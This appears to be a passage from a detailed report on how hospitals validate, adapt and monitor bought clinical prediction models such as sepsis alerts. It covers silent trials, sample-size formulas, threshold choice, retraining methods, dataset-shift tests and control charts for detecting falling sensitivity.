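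The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, and for three of the models they fell below the whole range of uncertainty that Epic had given. Random differences between hospitals would raise some results and lower others, so a shortfall across several products is more likely to come from how Epic tests them. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's published range for the current sepsis model comes from the three health systems used to train it. A model nearly always performs better at its training sites than elsewhere. Epic could not have tested the model at every future customer's site, but it could have tested it at one or two sites not used in training. The studies in the review varied widely in their methods and patients, so the averages are a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

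Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, that the current sepsis model has local adaptation built in, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise. This is a fair defence of version 2, since the review's search ended before the large studies of 2026 appeared. But more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 on version 2, according to figures Epic gave to Wong, Currey and colleagues. Those hospitals have had published evidence of version 1's weaknesses since 2021, and a better model was available from the same supplier. Epic has had the same evidence, and only Epic could repair version 1's main faults.

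## Testing a bought model at the site before use

A hospital can find many of these failures before clinicians receive any alerts. In a procedure called local validation, it runs the model on its own patients, hides the scores from clinicians and compares the scores with what happened to the patients. The hospital starts by matching its data to the model's inputs and ends by deciding whether to use, adapt or refuse the model. It needs something from the builder at nearly every step, and the test can fail if either firm withholds what the test requires.

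### Matching the hospital's data to the model's inputs

A normal blood lactate is about 1 in millimoles per litre and about 9 in milligrams per decilitre. If a model built for millimoles per litre receives the value in milligrams per decilitre, it will score a healthy patient as if in shock. Somebody has to check the unit, the time stamp and the code for a missing value for every input. The hospital knows what its fields contain, while the builder knows what inputs the model was designed for and what the software does with a blank.

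*The silent trial* (2022) describes how much a model's performance can depend on the file format of its inputs. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues in Toronto had built a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' blocked kidneys will need surgery. In its first test it had an AUROC of 0.90. On new patients between August and December 2020, the AUROC was 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right, so the team added age and side as inputs, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. After they saved the new images as JPEGs too, the image-only model reached 0.84.

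This team had built the model itself, so it could inspect the image-processing code. A hospital that had bought the model would have found a real age difference between its patients and the builder's, and both firms might have settled for that explanation.

An input can also be missing at the new site. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, tested a model across intensive-care records from Boston and Amsterdam. One input, blood urea nitrogen, was missing from 0.5% of the Boston data and 86.5% of the Amsterdam data. European laboratories often report urea instead, so some of the missing values may reflect a mapping problem rather than a lack of tests. The version trained in Boston had an AUROC of 0.77 in Amsterdam, compared with 0.89 for the same design trained in Amsterdam. If a builder treats its list of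 inputs as a trade secret, the hospital cannot check for gaps like this one.

Even careful mapping can miss differences between databases. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, converted three intensive-care databases to common names and units. The values for band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, still ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others, perhaps because the laboratories report them differently.

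### Fixing the outcome and running the model silently

The two firms should agree on what counts as a case before either of them sees a result. At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by 0.09, so whoever picks the definition after seeing the results can decide the dispute. The agreement should also cover the other counting rules. Tranchellini and colleagues used Sepsis-3, but they also required three days of continuous antibiotics and excluded patients who had sepsis before intensive care or within six hours of arriving there. A hospital that applied plain Sepsis-3 to everyone would get a different figure from the same model. If the builder does not disclose its counting rules, the hospital can still measure how well the alert works on its wards, but it can't tell whether its patients explain the gap between its own figure and the builder's.

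The hospital then connects the model to live data and stores the scores without showing them to anyone who treats patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this silent evaluation as "prospective, non-interventional testing" in the intended clinical setting. The test uses live data because old records can misstate when information became available. A laboratory result that arrived at noon may be recorded under the time of the blood draw, eight in the morning, so a test on old records would give the model the result four hours before anyone had it. The hospital hides the scores because alerts can change the outcomes they predict. If a nurse sees an alert and the patient gets antibiotics early, the patient's organs may never fail, and the useful alert would be counted as false.

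The builder controls whether the hospital can run this test, because the software must calculate scores without displaying them and let the hospital export every score with its timestamp. If the hospital can export only the alerts, it cannot calculate an AUROC or see what a different threshold would have done. The hospital must supply the outcomes.

Some buyers already work this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British test of software that reads chest X-rays. Radiologists could not see the output, and the results helped to set the configuration and prepare the safety documents. But calling a test a "silent trial" guarantees little about its quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist. In it, Lana Tikhomirov,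 the review's corresponding author, says that some trials used measures with no clinical use and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

### How many cases the test needs

The invented hospital from the first section has 1,500 encounters a month, 30 of them with sepsis, and an alert that should catch 60% of cases. To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs this many cases:

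*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*²

Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05², or 369 cases. At 2% prevalence, the hospital must collect about 18,450 encounters to find them, which takes a year. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) recommends about this precision, a 95% interval no wider than 10 points in total. With a margin of 10 points on either side, 93 cases are enough.

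Whittle and colleagues give similar formulas for positive predictive value (PPV) and for the ratio of observed to predicted cases, which is a simple check on calibration. The table applies them to the invented hospital and to another with a tenth of its patients.

| What the hospital wants to know | What it must collect | 1,500 encounters a month | 150 encounters a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, within 5 points | 369 cases | 12 months | 10 years |
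| Sensitivity, within 10 points | 93 cases | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| Observed/predicted ratio, within about 20% | 98 cases | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| PPV, within 5 points | 150 alerts | 4 weeks | 9 months |
| PPV, within 2 points | 934 alerts | 6 months | 4.7 years |

PPV takes the least time to measure because alerts are much more common than cases. It also takes less work because staff have to review only the patients who set off an alert. To measure sensitivity, they must find the cases the alert missed, which could be anywhere in the hospital. In the example, one month of silent running would show a PPV between about 6% and 16%, so the hospital would know before going live that the builder's 28% did not apply to it.

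The hospital can get a year of data without waiting a year if the builder supplies a version of the model that can score old records. The hospital can then measure sensitivity on last year's patients and use a shorter silent run to check the live connection. Without that version, it has to choose between a long delay and a rough estimate of sensitivity.

An imprecise test result can also be unfair to the builder. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 small validations of a COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, in which the model's predictions were exactly right by design. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated risk still ranged from 0 to about 30%. A hospital with an unlucky sample would have complained about a sound model. Riley and colleagues also caution against the common rule that 100 cases and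 100 non-cases are enough. With 100 cases, the invented hospital could only place the model's sensitivity somewhere between 50% and 70%.

### Checking groups of patients separately

A site test needs enough cases from each subgroup to measure how well the model works for that subgroup. If a fifth of the invented hospital's sepsis patients speak little English, a year of data will contain 72 of them, and the hospital will be able to estimate the alert's sensitivity for that group only to within 11 percentage points.

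Kwong and colleagues split their final results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. They found a sensitivity above 90% in every group with any cases, and took this as support for the model's safety. For girls it was 100%, but the test data contained only six blocked kidneys from girls. Detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

The builder may have data on many more patients in each subgroup than a hospital does, but its results may not hold at a particular hospital. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compares the errors of several readmission models for Black and White patients in Maryland and Florida. With two of the models, most Maryland hospitals had more false alarms among Black patients and more missed readmissions among White patients. The size of the gap varied between hospitals, more so in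 Florida. A hospital therefore needs both the builder's subgroup figures, to know which groups to check, and its own records of race, sex and language, to check them, because an average can conceal a group for whom the alert barely works.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold from another site is only a starting point. In Tan and colleagues' study, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for the Boston model was 0.27 in Boston and 0.43 in Amsterdam. Kwong and colleagues had set their threshold to catch 90% of blocked kidneys. On the first set of new patients, with the file format corrected, the image-only model caught 99% of blocked kidneys but correctly cleared only 26% of the others.

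The right threshold also depends on how much extra work a caught case is worth, which cannot be determined from data. Over a year, the invented hospital's alert would catch 216 cases, miss 144 and raise 1,764 false alarms. Suppose that a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 45% and raises specificity to 95%. False alarms would halve to 882, but missed cases would rise to 198, so the hospital would avoid about 16 false alarms for each additional case missed. Its clinicians should keep the lower threshold if they think catching one more case is worth 20 needless checks, but raise it if they think it is worth only 10. Statisticians call this kind of weighing "net benefit". Riley and colleagues advise researchers to choose the threshold with clinical experts and patient groups.

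The hospital should choose the alarm threshold, because its nurses check the alarms and its patients are at risk when the model misses a case. It can do so only if the builder lets it see the model's scores and change the threshold. A builder that fixes the threshold for all its customers has a weaker case when one of them complains of too many alarms, because it made the choice for them.

### Ways to adapt a model

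The hospital now has to decide what to do with the model, preferably using a minimum standard it wrote down before the test. A model that ranks patients well by risk but estimates the risks wrongly is usually worth adapting. If the model ranks patients badly even after someone has checked the inputs, the hospital needs to find a substantially different model or go without one.

| Method | What changes | What the builder must supply | What the hospital must supply |
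|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Which scores raise an alert | Scores and control of the setting | Outcomes |
| Recalibration | The risk attached to each score | Scores | Outcomes |
| Fine-tuning | Some of the parameters | The parameters, or a tool that adjusts them | Inputs and outcomes |
| Retraining | All the parameters, starting from the builder's values | The parameters, or a tool that adjusts them | Inputs and outcomes |
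| Training on pooled data | The whole model | Its training data, or a secure place to combine both sets | Inputs and outcomes that it may lawfully share |

Recalibration usually means fitting two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the hospital's own outcomes:

log-odds(new risk) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(old risk)

Changing *a* raises or lowers all the risks, and changing *b* spreads them out or draws them together. The first section's correction for prevalence is the simplest case, in which *b* is 1 and *a* is the logarithm of 0.32, or about −1.14. As long as *b* is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot fix an alert that ranks them badly.

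Changing the parameters can alter the order in which the model ranks patients, but it uses data the hospital also needs for testing, because the adapted model must be tested on patients whose data weren't used to adapt it. The invented hospital would have to divide its 360 sepsis cases a year between training and testing, which would make both less reliable. Adaptation also makes it less clear who built the model, and in some cases it can make the hospital the legal builder.

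### What worked at each data size

Tranchellini and colleagues at ETH Zurich published the most direct comparison of these methods in March 2026. They used 216,536 intensive-care stays from a Swiss hospital, a Boston hospital and a group of American hospitals. They trained neural networks of three designs to predict sepsis six hours ahead, then moved them between the Swiss and American data in four combinations. They also varied how much data the receiving site had: none, up to 8,000 stays, 8,000 to 32,000, or more than 32,000.

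They compared five strategies. A site could use the model unchanged, adjust it to local data, train a new model on local data alone, or pool both sites' data. The fifth strategy, supervised domain adaptation, also trains on both sites' data, but with a penalty when the network represents the two sets of patients differently:

total loss = builder-data loss + site-data loss + λ × difference between the two representations

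A larger λ pushes the network harder towards features that look alike at both sites.

Unchanged models did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.69, but a model trained only on local data could do worse when data were scarce. The convolutional network, generally the best of the three designs, scored 0.69 on Swiss patients when it came unchanged from the American group. Trained only on Swiss data, it scored 0.57 with 5% of the data (about 1,200 stays) and 0.75 with the full set.

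With up to 8,000 local stays, retraining the supplied model worked best, followed by pooling. Both beat fine-tuning and the unchanged model by up to 14% in AUROC. Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, domain adaptation did best and varied least. Above 32,000, the best method depended on the measure. Across all three designs, pooling had the highest average AUROC, while purely local training did best on a measure that gives more weight to false alarms.

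Fine-tuning consistently underperformed, although it is the standard choice in the research literature. The team used the term only for updating a network's final layers while the rest stays frozen. Updating all the parameters, which they called retraining, worked much better. This makes sense if the sites differ in their laboratory values and measurement habits, because the frozen early layers process those inputs. The result is a reason to ask a builder who offers "fine-tuning" exactly which parameters will change. It is not evidence against the local fitting that Epic's customers do, which adjusts a different kind of model in a different way.

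The ranking is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Each average across all designs comes from 12 results, and the Swiss test set contained only 170 stays with sepsis. The team did not measure alert counts or calibration, though they warn that a pooled model may predict too much risk at one hospital and too little at another. Tan and colleagues found a smaller benefit from pooling. In Amsterdam, the AUROC was 0.77 for the imported model, 0.84 for the pooled model and 0.89 for the locally trained model.

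The invented hospital's size band depends on whether encounters or sepsis cases are counted. With 18,000 encounters a year, it belongs in the middle band. But it has 360 sepsis cases, slightly fewer than the roughly 370 to 510 in 8,000 stays in the ETH databases, so by cases it falls just inside the smallest band, where retraining did best.

The better methods require more cooperation between the buyer and the builder. Retraining requires the builder's parameters or a tool that can change all of them. Domain adaptation and pooling require both firms' patient records in one training process. If the builder refuses all of this, a hospital can only set a new threshold and recalibrate the model.

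### Which hospitals test their models

In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those users, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using models from their health record supplier were less likely to test them than hospitals that had built their own.

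Chang and colleagues, at the US health-technology office ONC, found that 71% of model users had tested all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 63% in 2023, and 57% had tested them for bias. Another 11% had tested only some or a few for accuracy, and 15% did not know whether anyone had. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 47% of model users did accuracy tests, bias tests and monitoring after launch for most or all of their models, and 33% did none of the three on that scale.

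The averages hide a wide gap between kinds of hospital. These are ONC's figures for accuracy testing in 2024:

| Hospitals that use predictive models | Tested for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% |
| Independent | 41% |
| Urban | 75% |
| Rural | 60% |
| Customers of the largest record supplier | 80% |
| Customers of other record suppliers | 52% |

The share for independent hospitals was 44% the year before, so they did not improve as hospitals did overall. Even the higher figures may overstate how many hospitals test at their own site, because the question asked about tests on data "from your hospital or health system". A small hospital in a large system could answer yes if the model had been tested only at the system's main campus, where the patients may be quite different.

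According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and her colleagues suggest that hospitals skip testing for reasons that include cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it. Nong also points out that rural and poorer hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf, and these may suit a population very different from their own patients. Such hospitals therefore have the most reason to expect a shift, yet they are among the least likely to test for one.

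### What a small hospital can reasonably do

Some hospitals see too few cases to validate a model, even with enough money and training. The hospital with 150 encounters a month sees only three sepsis cases in that time, so it would need ten years to measure sensitivity to within 5 points, and the builder would have replaced the model by then. Not every hospital could therefore follow a rule that deployers must always validate, although the principle is sound and many researchers support it. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review of silent trials, told Adelaide University that she would like such trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI.

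Small hospitals could use a shared testing service. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, mention the Health AI Partnership, one of several joint efforts to help health organisations put AI into use, and suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build the capacity. A shared service can provide the statistician and the protocol that a 20-bed hospital lacks. It can also check the mapping of inputs, for which a few hundred records may be enough, but it can't give the hospital more sepsis cases to test the model on.

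If ten hospitals of this size in a region validated the model together, they would collect 369 cases in about a year. But the result would be an average, and hospitals within a single network can differ a good deal, as they did with version 1 of Epic's model. Pooling works best among hospitals that share a laboratory and a record system and have a similar mix of patients, and each hospital should still count its own false alarms.

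The builder could also run the test on the hospital's data. It knows the model's inputs, employs statisticians and, if it supplies the record system, may already have a connection to the data. The largest supplier's customers test at a high rate, perhaps because a builder's tools make the work easier, or perhaps because those customers have more money and staff. The builder might be biased in evaluating its own product, but the hospital can reduce that risk by fixing the outcome definition and the passing mark in advance and having its own clinicians review a sample of the charts.

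Many hospitals therefore cannot meet a demand for full validation at every site, but even the smallest can do part of it. It can confirm that the inputs arrive in the right fields and units, and it can run the alert silently for three months. That would produce about 50 alerts, of which five or six would be true, enough to rule out the builder's figure of 28%. It has to rely on a regional pool or the builder for an estimate of sensitivity. If it can't get one from either, it would do better to buy a different alert than to switch this one on without knowing how many cases it misses.

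## Detecting shift once the model is in use

A local validation describes the hospital only during the months of the test. A month later the laboratory may replace an analyser, or a nursing home may start sending its residents to the emergency department. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* also lists seasons, new clinical protocols and errors among the causes of change. Someone therefore has to keep checking the model, using its inputs, its scores or the patients' outcomes. Inputs and scores are available immediately, while outcomes arrive later but are the only direct evidence of whether the alerts are right.

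### Four tests on inputs

An input test compares a sample of records from a period when the model worked with a newer sample, such as last month's, to assess whether both could plausibly come from the same distribution. The test does not require data on outcomes.

The **population stability index (PSI)** comes from credit scoring. The hospital divides one input into bins and calculates the share of old records (*p*) and new records (*q*) in each bin *i*:

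PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

Suppose patients over 75 rise from 20% to 30% of encounters. With two bins, over 75 and everyone else, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.10 × ln(1.5) − 0.10 × ln(0.875), which is about 0.05. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so a hospital following it would dismiss a 50% rise in its share of patients over 75. The thresholds also don't adjust for sample size, and the PSI depends on the choice of bins.

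The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test** needs no bins. For every value *z*, it compares the share of old records at or below *z* with the share of new records, and it reports the largest gap:

*D* = max |*F*_old(*z*) − *F*_new(*z*)|

Software converts *D* into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. A hospital that tests 50 inputs at the 5% level will get some false alarms by chance, so the usual correction is to flag an input only if its p-value is below 0.1%. The KS test, like the PSI, examines one input at a time, so it would miss a change in which heart rate and temperature kept their usual ranges but stopped rising together.

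**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares whole patients. It uses a similarity function *k*, which is 1 for two identical records and close to 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = average *k*(old, old′) + average *k*(new, new′) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old patients resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is near zero. The software estimates how large a result chance could produce by shuffling the records between the two groups many times and recalculating. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of records, and the test loses power as the number of inputs per record grows.

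The fourth method is to train a **classifier to tell old records from new ones** and test it on records it has not seen. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. With 500 unseen records, split evenly between old and new, an accuracy of about 54% is enough to raise an alarm at the 5% significance level. Staff can then start investigating with the records that the classifier most confidently labels as new. However, the method needs enough new records to train the classifier.

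### How many records the tests need

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton made an early comparison of these tests on two standard collections of small images. They added noise to the images, rotated them or removed some examples of one class, then gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 altered images. The best method ran KS tests on an image classifier's output scores instead of on the pixels. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21%, 51% and 67% at the same sample sizes. The prevalence shift created by removing examples of one class was hard to detect. The best method found it 7% of the time from 200 images and 70% from 10,000.

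Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) found similar results for medical images in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They used 130,486 retinal photographs and a model that grades diabetic eye disease, and simulated clinics that saw only part of the original mix of patients or images. The old-versus-new classifier did best. With samples of 1,000, it always detected a shift to lower-quality images or to patients with other conditions. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the ratio of men to women 79% of the time.

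Such changes can matter to patients. The model's sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. The 50% figure, for Native American patients, is imprecise because it comes from only 261 test images. But sensitivity was nearly as low for White patients, at 54%, and that figure comes from 2,977 images.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) changed the mix of patients in sets of chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. Their test detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images in each sample, but with 500 it missed even the largest increase they tried. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

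The invented hospital, with 1,500 encounters a month, would take almost three months to see 4,000 patients. X-rays differ from laboratory values, so the number may not apply to a sepsis alert. But if it is even roughly right, input tests offer their main advantage, speed, only when changes are large and sudden. They would be good at catching a change like the switch from JPEG to PNG files that disabled the Toronto kidney model.

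### A change that no input test can find

Concept shift can leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. For example, a sepsis alert might use fever as its only input and fire for every patient who has one. From one month to the next, a virus might replace bacteria as the usual cause of fever, while a new transplant unit brings in patients whose weakened immune systems often produce no fever when they have sepsis.

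| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 24 | 12 |
| Patients without fever | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 6 | 18 |
| All sepsis cases | 30 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| PPV | 8% | 4% |

Both months have 300 patients with fever and 1,200 without. Since P(*x*) is identical, a test on the inputs will raise an alarm no more often than it would by chance, however many records it gets. Monitoring the model's scores would not help, because the model calculates them from the same inputs. Counting sepsis cases would not help either, because there are 30 in each month. The hospital can discover this failure only by matching alerts to cases, patient by patient.

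Real models have more inputs, and some may change along with the risk. If the alert also used medication orders, for example, an input test would pick up the transplant patients' drugs. The hospital would have been lucky to choose a model with that input, because the cause of a concept shift may not affect the inputs.

### Large changes that do no harm

An input test can also raise an alarm when the model is working as well as ever. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, built a case in which the alarm had to be irrelevant. They used two public models that read chest X-rays. Each model condenses an image into 1,024 numbers and calculates 18 disease scores as weighted sums of them. Because there are far more numbers than scores, the numbers can change in ways that leave every score unchanged.

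The researchers made three such changes, small to large, in each model. The scores stayed the same to 13 decimal places. An MMD test on a compressed version of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm all six times, and the same test on the scores never did. The first test correctly detected a change in the data, but a hospital that switched off the model in response would have lost a working tool.

They also distorted the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the scores in 52%. The best predictor of harm depended on how they measured it. The average change in predicted probabilities was the best guide to errors in those probabilities, but it predicted loss of AUROC less well than guessing the average loss seen under other distortions. A hospital therefore has to decide which failure it most wants to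 avoid before it chooses what to monitor. Both models had average AUROCs (0.73 and 0.71) below the preset minimum of 0.75. The researchers found the same gap between detection and harm, however, in two further models that scored above 0.75.

Kore and colleagues saw something similar happen naturally in 239,235 X-rays that covered the arrival of COVID-19. A test that combined images and scores detected the change, though with a delay, while the model's AUROC stayed about the same. They take this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as performance, because a hospital can use an alarm to decide when to pay experts to label new X-rays. That is sensible where labels are expensive, but it means an input alarm justifies checking the model rather than switching it off.

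### Harmful shifts in Toronto hospital records

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a hospital risk alert. The team used the records of 143,049 patients on general wards at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Their detector runs an MMD test on the model's output scores, so it needs no outcomes from the new period. They chose this combination because it worked best on artificial shifts.

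The detector raised an alarm when a model was moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. At one hospital, it detected changes in how many patients received two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting). It did not detect a switch at two hospitals to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to diagnose heart attacks. It found no shift from COVID-19 over the pandemic period as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020.

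Several of these shifts worsened performance. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the changes in blood testing, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in BNP testing. A hospital that monitored only the overall AUROC would have had trouble detecting losses of this size in a small group.

Subasri and colleagues also simulated retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, which worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. They report that retraining after alarms raised the AUROC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. For a gain that large, the unchanged model would have had to be close to guessing, but its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 on test data from 2019 and 2020 in the diagnostic groups they describe.

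### Estimating performance without outcomes

Some methods use the model's scores to estimate how well it is doing before anyone knows the outcomes. Each depends on an assumption that the hospital cannot check without those outcomes.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate how common the outcome has become. They call the method black-box shift estimation because it uses only a model's predictions. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *a* of patients with an alert, the estimated prevalence is:

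*π* = (*a* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

The invented hospital's alert fires for 11% of patients and has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The formula gives (0.11 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1), or 2%, which is the correct prevalence. The hospital or the builder can then use it to calculate the expected PPV. The formula works even for an inaccurate alert, unless the alert performs exactly at chance, which makes the denominator zero. The general version, for more than two outcomes, requires that the table of predicted against true outcomes can be inverted.

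The method assumes that only prevalence shifts, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If sensitivity falls to 45% instead, the alert fires for 10.7% of patients and the formula gives a prevalence of 1.4%. The hospital would conclude that sepsis had become rarer, when the alert was missing more of it. Random variation is also a problem when cases are rare. One month of alerts gives the prevalence only to within about 3 percentage points, which is useless for an outcome that affects 2% of patients. A whole year gives it to within about 1 point.

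Average thresholded confidence, from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimates accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. It has two steps:

1. On old cases with known outcomes, find the confidence level that the model exceeds as often as it is right. If it is right 90% of the time, this is the level that 90% of its predictions exceed.
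2. On new cases, count the share of predictions above that level. If it is 80%, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

In experiments, mostly on images, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. It assumes that confidence means the same thing at the new site as at the old one, so a model that is just as confident as before but wrong more often will pass the check.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare outcome. The invented hospital's alert is correct for 89.4% of patients. If its sensitivity fell to 45%, it would still be correct for 89.1%, because nearly all patients have no sepsis and the alert treats them as before. The hospital could therefore estimate accuracy perfectly and still learn almost nothing about missed cases. Badea and colleagues mention newer methods that estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for chest X-rays, but these too can fail when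 a shift changes the errors without changing the scores.

### Control charts for outcomes

Once outcomes are available, the hospital can monitor the alert with the methods factories use to monitor their products. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends statistical control charts, which plot a measure over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. The limits separate ordinary variation from a change that needs an explanation.

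The simplest chart plots each month's sensitivity. With 30 cases a month and a true sensitivity of 60%, the conventional limits, set three standard errors either side of 60%, are 33% and 87%. If sensitivity fell to 45%, the monthly figure would fall below the lower limit in only about 7% of months, so the hospital would wait 14 months on average for an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small signs of trouble. After each sepsis case, the hospital updates a running total *S*:

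new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + 0.60 − caught)

Here "caught" is 1 if the alert flagged the patient in time and 0 if not. A missed case therefore adds 0.60 and a caught case subtracts 0.40. At 60% sensitivity these balance out, apart from random drift. At 45% the total rises by 0.15 per case on average, or 4.5 a month.

The limit for *S* must account for repeated testing. A hospital that tested each month's cases separately at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. For this chart, a limit of about 21 keeps the chance of a false alarm near 5% for the whole year. If sensitivity fell at the start of the year, *S* would reach 21 after roughly four and a half months.

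Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, set alarm limits that change over time. Their software simulates many histories in which the model's performance never changes. It then sets the limit at each point so that only a permitted share of these histories, such as 10% by the end, has crossed it. In their simulations, the method kept to the permitted rate only when it began with enough data from before the change. A hospital that collects too little data in its silent run will therefore get too many false alarms later. They also tried the method on a calculator for the risk of nausea after surgery. It raised an alarm about an unchanging version of the calculator during the pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

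### How long it takes to notice missed cases

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from *s₀* to *s₁*, with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success:

*n* = [1.645 × √(*s₀*(1 − *s₀*)) + 0.842 × √(*s₁*(1 − *s₁*))]² / (*s₀* − *s₁*)²

This gives 67 cases for a fall from 60% to 45%. At 30 cases a month, the hypothetical hospital needs a little over two months to collect them. In that time the alert will miss about 10 more patients than it would have at 60%.

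The hospital needs at least two months to detect the fall in sensitivity. That estimate assumes that it runs a single test, that all 67 cases come after the fall, and that it knows the old sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate the old sensitivity from its own patients, it needs about 136 cases from before the fall and 136 from after, or four and a half months of each.

Monitoring only the alerts would be less work, as in the silent test, but slower. If sensitivity fell to 45% and nothing else changed, PPV would fall from 10.9% to 8.4%. Detecting that drop would take about 890 alerts, or five and a half months. Alerts are more common than cases, but most are false whether or not the model is failing, so they contain little information about the cases it misses.

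Outcomes also come late. For sepsis, the delay may be a few days plus the time staff need to review the charts. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, outcomes are not complete until a month after discharge. Subasri and colleagues argue that for outcomes such as death, waiting for a visible decline in the model's performance is impractical, so they built a detector that works without outcomes. The argument is weaker for a sepsis alert, because a delay of a few days is short compared with the two months it takes to collect enough cases.

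### When a good alert looks bad

Once staff can see the alerts, a correct alert can prevent the outcome it predicts, a problem that silent testing avoids. At the invented hospital, the alert flags 18 of the 30 patients who would develop sepsis each month. Suppose nurses respond quickly and treatment stops 9 of the 18 from meeting the criteria for sepsis. The hospital will then record 21 cases, of which the alert caught 9 and missed 12. The alert's measured sensitivity is 43%, and its measured PPV is 5.5% instead of 10.9%. The model has not changed, but these figures look slightly worse than if its sensitivity had really fallen to 45%.

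An alert's measured performance falls as staff respond to it better. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools in the Presence of Confounding*. In one simulation, a model raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points. Its measured sensitivity was then about 40% below the true value, and its measured PPV about 65% below. Ansari, Baur and Admon warn that a hospital might therefore update or abandon an effective model.

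The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If staff give less treatment to patients whom the model marks as likely to die, more of those patients will die, as predicted.

Ansari and colleagues propose to add the prevented cases back in:

true sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

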